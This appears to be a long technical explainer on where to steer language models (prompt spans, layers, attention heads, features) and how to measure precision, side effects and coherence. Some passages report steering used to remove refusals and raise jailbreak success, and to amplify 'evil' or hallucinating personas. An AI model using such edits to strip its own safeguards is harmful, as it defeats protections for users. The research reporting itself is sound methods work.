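# Choosing Where to Steer a Language Model: Prompt Spans, Layers, Attention Heads, Features and Circuits

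## What steering changes inside a language model

Steering changes what a language model does while it runs by altering some of the intermediate values it computes on its way from a prompt to the next word. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned from data, unchanged, whereas retraining rewrites them. Researchers have used steering to make models more or less sycophantic, to strengthen or weaken refusals, to set a tone, and to make a model keep to one instruction in a long prompt. Steering also takes little compute. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, report that one of their edits took under five minutes to prepare on a single graphics processor, while retraining the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

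Every steering method acts on a target, which can be a phrase in the prompt, a layer of the network, or a single number among many thousands. How the model is built determines which targets are available.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token's position in the text. Every later component adds its output to that total.

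The components sit in layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$ at position $t$. In the form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, use, which leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the update is

$$m_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})$$

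$$h_{\ell+1,t} = m_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_{\ell,t})$$

No component overwrites the stream. Its state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added.

The two blocks do different jobs, and the arguments in the equations show it. The MLP takes in one position at a time. Attention takes in all the positions up to $t$, and it is the only place where information moves from one token to another. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head converts the stream at every position into a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the stream itself. To compute its output at position $t$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each token up to and including $t$. It divides these scores by the square root of the head's width and passes them through a softmax, a function that makes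 them positive and makes them sum to one. The results are the attention weights $A_{t,j}$. The head then averages the values $u_j$ using those weights:

$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, u_j$$

Queries and keys therefore settle which tokens a head draws on, and values settle what it takes from them.

Textbook descriptions stack the outputs of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix $W$, which makes the attention block look like a single unit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one can cut $W$ into blocks, one per head, and get the same result as a sum:

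$$\left[W^1, \dots, W^H\right]\begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} W^i z^i$$

Each attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream, and no head depends on the output of another head in the same layer. This makes it possible to edit heads one at a time. Changing head 5's vector leaves the vectors from the other heads in that layer unchanged, although the new total will affect later layers.

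After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream state by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the final state is a sum, each score can be split into one contribution per component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Several methods for finding a steering target use these contributions.

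### Attention steering and activation steering

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides steering methods into two families by what they control. One family, attention steering, changes how much weight the model gives to chosen tokens in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a long biography followed by an instruction to return the person's occupation in JSON format. The user marks the instruction, and the method raises the share of attention that goes to it. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which does this in selected attention heads by shrinking the weights on all other tokens and then rescaling so that the weights again sum to one. The user has to say which text matters but does not have to define a behavior.

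Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal states, usually to control a property of the output, such as flattery or refusal, that need not appear in the prompt. Prompting can serve the same purpose, but *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes it as adding new token representations, whereas activation steering modifies existing ones.

Attention steering and activation steering are easier to tell apart by purpose than by mechanism. The attention method of Li and colleagues edits key vectors, which are also internal states. Activation steering can also redirect attention unintentionally. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) note in *Don't Lose Focus* that adding a vector to the residual stream simultaneously alters the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs that later components compute from it.

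They isolate the effect in a simpler case, where a vector $r$ goes only into a head's queries, with strength $\lambda$. The score of token $j$, whose key is $k_j$, then changes by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head. A shift that was equal for every token would cancel in the softmax. In practice it varies with the key, so some tokens gain attention and others lose it. On a mix of mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following tasks with about 250 tokens of context, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens held 80% of a head's attention, and that steering often drew attention away from those few, more severely as $\lambda$ grew. This gives one concrete route by which a vector meant to make a model more truthful can make it worse at unrelated reasoning.

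### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

The vector for activation steering usually comes from contrast pairs, matched examples with and without the wanted property. One question that Panickssery and colleagues used asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Answer A consents and answer B refuses. The two prompts in the pair are identical except for the letter at the end. The researchers run the model on both, record the residual stream at one layer at the position of that letter, and subtract one record from the other. Averaging over $n$ pairs gives the difference-in-means vector:

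$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right) = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The second equality holds because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The method therefore also works on unpaired sets of examples, even of different sizes.

A simple model shows what pairing and averaging each contribute. Suppose the activation on the positive example of pair $i$ is $c_i + p + e_i^{+}$ and the activation on the negative example is $c_i + e_i^{-}$, where $c_i$ is what the two prompts share, $p$ is the contribution of the property, and the $e$ terms are random noise with mean zero. Subtraction removes $c_i$ exactly, and averaging shrinks the noise as the number of pairs $n$ grows, leaving something close to $p$. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair, which leaves all the noise in, so Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds. More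 complex methods have appeared since, but the plain average remains a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, uses it after reviewing several alternatives.

The edit itself is one addition,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where the strength $\alpha$ sets how far to push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the property. With a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and a strength of 2, the model told a user who proposed eating only dessert that this was a great idea. At −2 it explained why dessert makes a poor diet. Much larger strengths made the text worse, both to human readers and to the GPT-4 model that graded it.

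Adding a vector is a natural way to steer a model because the model's own components pass information to later layers by addition. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locus* that later layers process an injected vector as they would the output of one more component. This explains why a model can take in such an edit, but it does not predict the result. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, objects that the changed state passes through each later layer's normalization and nonlinear MLP, which alter that layer's output in ways the architecture does not fix in advance. The objection seems right. The claim that adding $v$ produces more of the property is an experimental finding that needs checking for each model and behavior.

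### Why a broad edit can be imprecise

We modeled contrast pairs above as differing only in the property and in random noise. If the two sides also differ systematically in something else, $b$, then averaging gives $v = p + b$, no matter how many examples of the same kind we collect.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a difference. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. They computed a close variant of the difference-in-means vector, which subtracts the average of all the concept means from the concept's mean. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the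 same direction. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, out of a maximum of 2. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

Answer labels can enter a steering vector in the same way. If a model's mistakes fall mostly in one answer class, a vector built from correct and incorrect runs largely encodes a preference for one label over the other. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for a task with the labels "entailment" and "contradiction". The consent question carries a similar risk. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by whether the final letter was A or B, so if A were always the wanted answer in the dataset, the vector would also encode the letter.

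Even a perfectly clean vector has to be added somewhere in the model, and in the residual stream, different properties have to share space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspect that steered text loses coherence because a vector taken from the stream includes unrelated material, which the edit also amplifies. As indirect evidence, they found that editing only three attention heads produced the intended personas with less loss of coherence than editing the whole stream.

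Steering can also have opposite effects within a single attention head. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that steering some individual dimensions of one head in LLaMA2-7B-Chat raised accuracy on yes/no questions, while steering others lowered it.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering toward one behavior changes others. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each and had another model score every output on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. These side effects occurred at usable steering strengths, because the researchers had excluded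 strengths that made the text degenerate. All the edits changed the full width of the residual stream at one layer, so the results don't show how many of the side effects a narrower edit would have avoided.

### The choices, and the size of each edit

A general form of the edit puts the choices side by side. Let $a_{c,\ell,t}$ be the activation of component $c$ in layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Then

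$$a'_{c,\ell,t} = a_{c,\ell,t} + \alpha\,(s \odot v)$$

where $s$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches individual dimensions on or off, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The practitioner picks:

- the positions $t$: one token, the generated text only, or every token including the prompt
- the layers $\ell$
- the component $c$: the residual stream, the output of an attention or MLP block, or a single head
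- the dimensions that $s$ leaves switched on, or in some methods a learned direction called a sparse autoencoder feature
- the strength $\alpha$

These are separate choices. For example, a vector can go into one layer at every token or into every layer at one token.

Choosing where to extract a steering vector is separate from choosing where to inject it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the injection method fixed and changed only the text and positions from which they read activations. Reading at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior gave an average success rate of 0.476 across three models, compared with 0.198 for averaging over the tokens of an answer that displayed the behavior. A disappointing result at some layer or head may therefore come from a poor vector rather than a poor choice of target.

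The targets differ greatly in size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer has 32 attention heads, so each head is 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers wide.

| Target | Calculation | Numbers edited per token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Three attention heads | 3 × 128 | 384 |
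| One dimension | 1 | 1 |

These counts are per token, so steering one layer throughout a 200-token answer edits 819,200 numbers. They also apply only at the point where the edit is made, which for the three heads is their raw outputs, before the output matrix. That matrix spreads the 384 numbers over all 4,096 dimensions of the stream, but at that layer the edit can still move the stream in at most 384 independent directions.

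Editing fewer components does not reliably make the effect weaker or stronger. Tallini and colleagues compared how well a difference-in-means edit at every layer and the few-head method of Izawa and colleagues reduce toxic output. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the every-layer edit cut toxicity by 79% and the few-head method cut it by 12%. On DeepSeek-7B, the few-head method did better, cutting toxicity by 93% compared with 82% for the every-layer edit.

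## Deciding what to control and how to measure precision

The size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect, so a practitioner does better to start by asking what behavior should change and whether the model already has the information it needs. The answers usually indicate whether to edit a prompt span, an internal activation or a circuit.

### Matching the target to the behavior

A prompt span is a natural target when the prompt already contains what the model needs but the model underuses it, as can happen to the JSON instruction after the long biography. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) note that models can break instructions when the context is long or when other text in the prompt conflicts with them. Attention weights sum to one, so emphasizing the instruction reduces attention to the rest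 of the prompt. With too much emphasis, a model may follow the format perfectly but lose track of the facts it was supposed to format.

Activation edits suit a disposition, such as a tone or a readiness to flatter, that should run through the whole answer and for which contrast pairs are easy to collect. The division between activation and attention methods is not sharp, however. Guardieiro and colleagues compared steering methods on 15 tasks, some of which asked for an emotion or a persona. They wrote each wanted behavior as an instruction and raised attention to it in every head of Llama 3 8B. In their measurements, this matched or beat both the instruction alone and the best of five activation methods, chosen separately for each task. They designed the attention method themselves, but the comparison makes attention steering a candidate for any disposition that can be stated in a sentence.

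A circuit is worth considering when someone has already traced how the model carries out the behavior, because the edit can then act on the responsible step without disturbing the other work of the same layers. Tracing takes the most effort. Zhang and colleagues list circuit discovery as one of six ways to localize a behavior, and the other five are mostly simpler. A circuit is a poor starting point for controlling a broad style with no known mechanism.

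### Prompting as the baseline

Plain prompting is the baseline to beat whenever words can describe the behavior. It needs no access to the model's internals, and activation edits can only partly reproduce its effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* shows that, under certain conditions, changing an existing token's vector can produce the same attention output as adding a prompt token. But the required change depends on the query, so one fixed vector will generally not match a prompt's effect throughout a text.

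*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Its benchmark, SteerScope, measures how clearly responses express a target concept and tracks eleven side effects, including lost fluency, worse mathematics, social bias and susceptibility to jailbreaks. No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects on average.

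In that comparison, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and these prompts did much better than a fixed template. The table gives some of the English-language results for the smaller model, with each adjustable method at the strength that gave it the best combined score. Concept expression, relevance and fluency are each scored from 0 to 2, and the last column divides the gain in concept expression by the sum of the losses in relevance and fluency.

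| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 7.7 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 2.4 |
| A-PSR (learned edit at all layers) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 2.4 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.6 |

A-PSR, which learns its steering directions and adjusts the strength from token to token, produced more of the concept than the best prompt. It also reduced relevance and fluency more than four times as much as that prompt did.

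This does not show whether prompting would beat a well-chosen target. Yang and colleagues made every single-layer edit at layer 20 in both models and did not search for a better layer. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and just under halfway through the larger one. Prompts also have no strength setting, and some activation methods reached levels of concept expression that prompting did not.

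### Precision as a ratio

The last column of the table is a measure of precision: the wanted change obtained per unit of unwanted change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, offer a more careful version. They steer a model to change one kind of behavior, such as refusal or hallucination, and test it on many others. Let $y_d$ be the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score after. With $P$ the set of datasets for the target behavior and $O$ the set for everything else,

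$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 counts as 0.125. Entanglement is the typical size of the change elsewhere, and precision is effectiveness divided by entanglement.

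Entanglement squares each change in score, so it counts improvements as well as losses. SteerScope averages signed losses, so a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another. If steering raises one score by 0.1 and lowers a second by 0.1, the signed average is 0 and the entanglement is 0.1. This cancellation is a practical concern because Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. They also found that the ranking of methods depended on which side effect they measured. It is safer to keep the separate scores next to any average.

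A ratio also leaves out how much changed. Siu and colleagues report similar precision for two methods applied to Qwen-2.5-7B, 9.68 for one that removes refusals and 8.37 for one that reduces bias. But the first had an effectiveness above 50%, while none of the bias edits reached 20%.

### Strengths, held-out prompts and random targets

Precision usually depends on strength, so a comparison at one setting is unreliable. Suppose an edit of strength $\alpha$ has a wanted effect of $10\alpha$ and a harm of $2\alpha^2$. The ratio is $5/\alpha$, so halving the strength doubles the apparent precision even though the target is the same. The same $\alpha$ can also have different effects at different targets. Izawa and colleagues tried strengths up to 10 on the residual stream and up to 14 on single attention heads, because editing a few heads raised the wanted trait more gradually. At equal $\alpha$,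 editing the heads could have seemed less harmful simply because the edit did less. A fair comparison tests each target over a range of strengths to find which gives more of the wanted change at the same level of harm.

One can also limit the harm while choosing the layer and strength. Siu and colleagues discarded every combination that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter takes little compute because it checks only one token per prompt, but for the same reason it can't detect an answer that starts well and degrades later.

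Held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing the target or building the vector, are as important for measuring side effects as for measuring the intended effect. Yang and colleagues tuned edits on English prompts, then applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference-in-means vector kept nearly all of its effect, with a concept gain of 0.309 compared with 0.314 in English, but its relevance loss rose from 0.265 to 0.606 and its fluency loss from 0.260 to 0.578. Measuring only the concept gain would have hidden these losses. Of the 13 methods they compared, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English.

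Comparing the chosen target with random ones shows whether the selection procedure helped. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a random 3% of attention heads could make a model's feedback less sycophantic in 100% of cases, on the same prompts used to build the steering vectors. No selection method could have beaten that score, so the test could not show whether selection helped. A random target should contain the same number of components as the chosen one and be steered at the same range of strengths. SteerScope includes a different control, a vector built after shuffling examples between the positive and negative sets, which tests the direction of the edit but not its location.

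### Coherence can collapse while benchmark scores hold

All of this assumes that the tests for unwanted change can detect it. Izawa and colleagues checked that assumption for three common tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for fluency. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

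They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character. They added the steering vector to the residual stream at one layer, on every token of the response. For each persona, they generated answers to 20 questions under ten system prompts, five that asked for the persona and five that discouraged it, and repeated the procedure five times.

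Coherence fell whether the edit amplified or suppressed a persona, but it fell earlier and more steeply with amplification. MMLU scores dropped by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both directions, so it did not reflect the much sharper collapse in coherence under amplification. In Llama, perplexity tracked coherence more closely, though not exactly. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at smaller strengths.

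One of their examples shows a loss of coherence that these scores didn't reflect. With a system prompt asking for humor and no added vector, Qwen's advice on recycling scored 87.9 out of 100 for humor and 78.3 for coherence. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 raised humor slightly to 91.2 but lowered coherence to 45.6. At a strength of 2, coherence was 2.2 and much of the answer consisted of the word "like".

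The format of the tests probably explains much of the gap. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU do not let researchers examine how steering degrades a model's output. Rambling, for example, can't show up in a one-letter answer. Perplexity can miss degraded output too, because a loop of the same word is easy to predict and so scores well. A garbled answer can also pass a test that only checks whether it keeps to a word limit.

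MMLU is still worth measuring because it can reveal some kinds of damage. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues saw scores fall as they increased the steering strength and the share of heads they steered. But a stable score isn't evidence that long answers remain readable.

Izawa and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as a judge to score each answer from 0 to 100, once for the persona and once for coherence. For coherence, they instructed the judge to ignore whether the answer was correct, and they described a score of 50 as somewhat confused and rambling. They averaged the numbers among the judge's 20 most likely outputs, giving more weight to the likelier ones, instead of using only the most likely number.

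To check the judge, three people compared pairs of answers and picked the one that showed more of the persona or the one that was more coherent. They agreed with the judge on 92.8% of persona comparisons and 91.7% of coherence comparisons, with 60 pairs of each kind. But every pair set an answer that the judge had scored above 80 against one it had scored between 10 and 30. The agreement therefore shows that the judge can tell good answers from very bad ones, but not that it can tell an 83 from a 77. This matters because the researchers later set the threshold for acceptable text at 80.

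### Scoring a target across strengths

Each strength gives a target one pair of scores, a trait score $t$ (how strongly the persona shows) and a coherence score $c$. The pairs that no other setting beats on both scores form the target's Pareto frontier. Frontiers for different targets often cross, so the better target can depend on the level of coherence one asks for. Izawa and colleagues therefore average over a range of acceptable levels. For a frontier $P$, they first define the highest trait score available at coherence $c$ or better:

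$$t_P(c) = \max\{t' : (t',c') \in P,\ c' \ge c\}$$

They then average this from a floor $\tau$ up to a ceiling $c_{\max}$:

$$\text{Score}_\tau(P) = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - \tau}\int_\tau^{c_{\max}} t_P(c)\,dc$$

The ceiling is the lowest of the targets' maximum coherence values, which keeps the average within a range that every target can reach.

Take a target whose four strengths give (trait, coherence) pairs of (20, 95), (50, 88), (70, 82) and (90, 60), with a floor of 80 and a ceiling of 95. If we require coherence between 80 and 82, the best available trait score is 70. Between 82 and 88 it is 50, and between 88 and 95 it is 20. These intervals are 2, 6 and 7 points wide, so

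$$\frac{2 \times 70 + 6 \times 50 + 7 \times 20}{15} = \frac{580}{15} \approx 38.7$$

The strongest setting, with a trait score of 90, adds nothing because its coherence of 60 is below the floor.

The choice of floor can determine which target scores higher. Suppose a second target gives (40, 95), (45, 85) and (60, 70). With the floor at 80, it scores 41.7, more than the first target. With the floor at 60, it scores 47.9, while the first target scores 56.6. Reporting results for several floors would be sensible, since the human check did not test the judge near 80.

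Testing a target at more strengths can raise its $t_P(c)$ but never lower it, which favors the target tested at more strengths. Izawa and colleagues planned 11 strengths for the residual stream and 13 for the heads, with good reason, because the heads respond more slowly. Two extra settings are unlikely to account for large differences, but a close result would call for equally dense sampling of both targets.

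### Accepting or rejecting single responses

The Pareto score uses averages, which can hide a mix of excellent and useless answers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead accept or reject each response. Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rates the wanted concept from 1 to 5 and rates relevance and fluency from 0 to 2. A response succeeds only if it gets the top rating on all three, and the target's score is the share of responses that succeed.

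SteerScope combines the same three qualities more leniently, following AxBench. It rates each from 0 to 2 and takes the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

where $C$ is concept expression, $I$ is relevance to the instruction and $F$ is fluency. The result is 0 if any of them is 0. A relevant, fluent response that expresses the concept only partly gets $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$ out of 2, whereas the all-top-marks rule rejects it.

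The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose we test three targets on ten prompts each and rate every response from 0 to 2 for concept expression, relevance and fluency. Target A expresses the concept fully in five responses and not at all in the other five, and all ten are relevant and fluent. Target B expresses it partly in all ten, which are also relevant and fluent. Target C expresses it fully in all ten, and all are relevant, but eight score 0 for fluency.

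| Target | Mean concept score | Mean harmonic score | Responses with all top marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works half the time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| B: weak but steady | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| C: strong but mostly garbled | 2.0 | 0.4 | 20% |

Each rule produces a different winner. Scoring the concept alone favors C, which few people would want to use. The choice between A and B depends on the application. A designer changing a model's tone may want slight warmth in every reply, which the strict rule would give no credit. When the goal is to refuse dangerous requests, a half-refusal may be worthless, so the strict rule fits better.

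Many earlier studies detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which can count an apologetic style as a refusal. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found their rule more conservative than this phrase matching. Their concept question, which asks whether the steered response shows more hesitation than the original, has a related flaw because some responses hesitated and then answered anyway.

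One human annotator checked the judge on about 200 responses for each type of rating. Their agreement ranged from 82% for fluency and for sycophancy to 95% for verse. A good response has to pass three such ratings, so mistaken rejections can add up, and a difference of a few percentage points between two targets may come from the judge's errors.

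## Steering attention toward chosen spans of the prompt

Attention steering targets a span, which is a chosen set of prompt tokens that need not be contiguous. Most methods also restrict the edit to certain attention heads, and the number of heads they can safely include depends on how strongly the edit changes each one.

### How PASTA shifts attention

This line of work began in 2023 with PASTA, the method by Zhang and colleagues. Let $S$ be the span and $A_{t,j}$ the attention weight from position $t$ to token $j$ in one head. PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside $S$ by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then divides all the weights by their new total $C_t$:

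$$A'_{t,j} = \begin{cases} A_{t,j}/C_t & j \in S \\ \alpha A_{t,j}/C_t & j \notin S \end{cases} \qquad C_t = \sum_{j \in S} A_{t,j} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin S} A_{t,j}$$

This $\alpha$ shrinks attention and has nothing to do with the strength of an added vector. If the span starts with a share $\psi$ of the head's attention, it ends with

$$\psi' = \frac{\psi}{\psi + \alpha(1-\psi)}$$

Zhang and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.01. A span's share of a head's attention then rises from 10% to about 92% (0.10/0.109), or from 5% to 84%. Tokens within the span keep their weights relative to one another, and so do the tokens outside it. Results changed little with $\alpha$ as long as it stayed above zero. At zero, the steered heads give no attention to text outside the span, and the output degrades.

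### Profiling the heads

The researchers chose which heads PASTA edits by profiling them on several tasks. For each task, they took about 1,000 examples with the relevant span marked, steered one head at a time, and recorded how well the model did. They then ranked the heads for each task and kept only those in the top $k$ of every ranking. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so profiling four tasks takes about four million runs.

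With $k = 400$, 53 heads were in the top $k$ of all four rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 24, since $1{,}024 \times (400/1{,}024)^4 \approx 24$. Some heads therefore seem to respond to emphasis whatever the task, but the overlap is only about twice what chance would produce.

In two of the four tasks, the emphasized span is an instruction at the end of a biography. One instruction is to return the person's occupation as JSON, and the other is to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In BiasBios, the model has to give the person's occupation, and the emphasized span is the first sentence, which states it. In CounterFact, the prompt contains an old fact and a new one that contradicts it, and the emphasized span is the new fact. The table gives average scores over the four tasks, in percent.

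| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (zero-shot) | 67.3 | 45.0 |
| Span between asterisks | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Three worked examples (few-shot) | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| PASTA, heads profiled on the other three tasks | 85.9 | 77.8 |
| PASTA, test task included in profiling | 95.5 | 85.2 |

The fourth row is the better guide for anyone with a new task and no labeled examples, but its average doesn't show a failure on JSON formatting. There, heads profiled on the other tasks raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60.0% to 88.2%, but the rate of correct occupations inside the JSON fell from 54.9% to 49.1%.

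GPT-J shows the same problem more severely. With the task included in profiling, 91.5% of its outputs were valid JSON, but only 18.6% contained the right occupation, compared with 25.1% without steering. The likely cause is over-emphasis on the instruction, since the occupation is in the biography, outside the emphasized span. The intersection rule selects heads that help across tasks, but on GPT-J those heads worked badly for this one. When Zhang and colleagues instead steered the heads that ranked highest for JSON alone, GPT-J produced 85.7% valid JSON and 79.4% correct occupations.

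Steering all the attention heads made LLaMA-7B worse at JSON formatting than steering none. As the researchers steered more heads, the model followed the instruction more closely, until the content became less accurate and the text less fluent. The researchers recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

### Smaller pushes in every head

Two later methods steer every head and need no profiling. They steer much less strongly than PASTA, which may explain the apparent conflict with its result. PASTA multiplies the attention weights outside the span by 0.01. This increases the span's weight 100-fold relative to everything else, and is equivalent to adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the span's scores before the softmax.

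Guardieiro and colleagues' InstABoost adds a constant $B$ to the span's attention scores in every head and layer. They tuned the resulting multiplier, $M = e^B$, between 1 and 20. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), instead sets a target $\psi^*$ for the span's share of attention. If the span's current share $\psi$ in a head already meets the target, SpotLight leaves that head unchanged. Otherwise it multiplies the span's weight by $\psi^*/\psi$, which after rescaling brings the share to just below the target.

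The table applies the three rules to heads that start with different shares of attention on the span.

| Share before | PASTA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | InstABoost, $M = 10$ | SpotLight, target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.7% | 81.1% | 30% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 52.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 34.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A head that gives an instruction 0.1% of its attention probably serves another function. InstABoost barely changes such a head, which is why Guardieiro and colleagues argue that head selection is unnecessary with a small constant boost. PASTA's factor would move 9% of that head's attention to the instruction, so applying it to every head disturbs many that have little to do with the task. SpotLight moves just as much attention in these heads because its multiplier grows as the starting share shrinks, and it has the least effect on heads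 that already attend to the span.

Venkateswaran and Contractor used a 10% target for seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, the proportion of prompts for which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction rose from 0.42 to 0.51, compared with 0.44 for PASTA. On HotpotQA, the model answers questions from ten paragraphs, and the researchers emphasized the supporting facts. Exact-match accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.59, while PASTA brought no gain. With the same model, steering one head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, often gave worse IFEval scores than no steering. Steering all heads in all layers worked best.

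In the 15-task comparison by Guardieiro and colleagues, how much attention steering helped depended heavily on the kind of task. The table shows average success on Llama 3 8B.

| Task type | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| AI persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
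| Toxicity | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |

Emphasis helped most with emotions and did not help with question answering. The jailbreaking result is weaker evidence for InstABoost than it appears, because adding a random vector to the model's activations had a higher success rate, 0.825. PASTA was also at a disadvantage, because it used a fixed factor and a fixed rule for choosing heads, while the researchers tuned the other two methods on validation data.

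Too strong a push produces answers that obey the instruction and ignore the question. With an instruction to sound sad and a SpotLight target of 20%, the model gave a sad but relevant answer to a question about how to define art. At 40% it described its sadness and never mentioned art. Guardieiro and colleagues explain the tradeoff with a simplified model in which attention applies rules found in the prompt. If $m$ applicable rules come from the instruction and $k$ from the rest of the prompt, a multiplier $M$ makes the instruction harder to override by a factor of

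$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

With two instruction rules, eight others and $M = 10$, this is 2.8. The weight on each of the other rules falls by the same factor, whether the rule is an attempt to subvert the instruction or a detail the answer needs.

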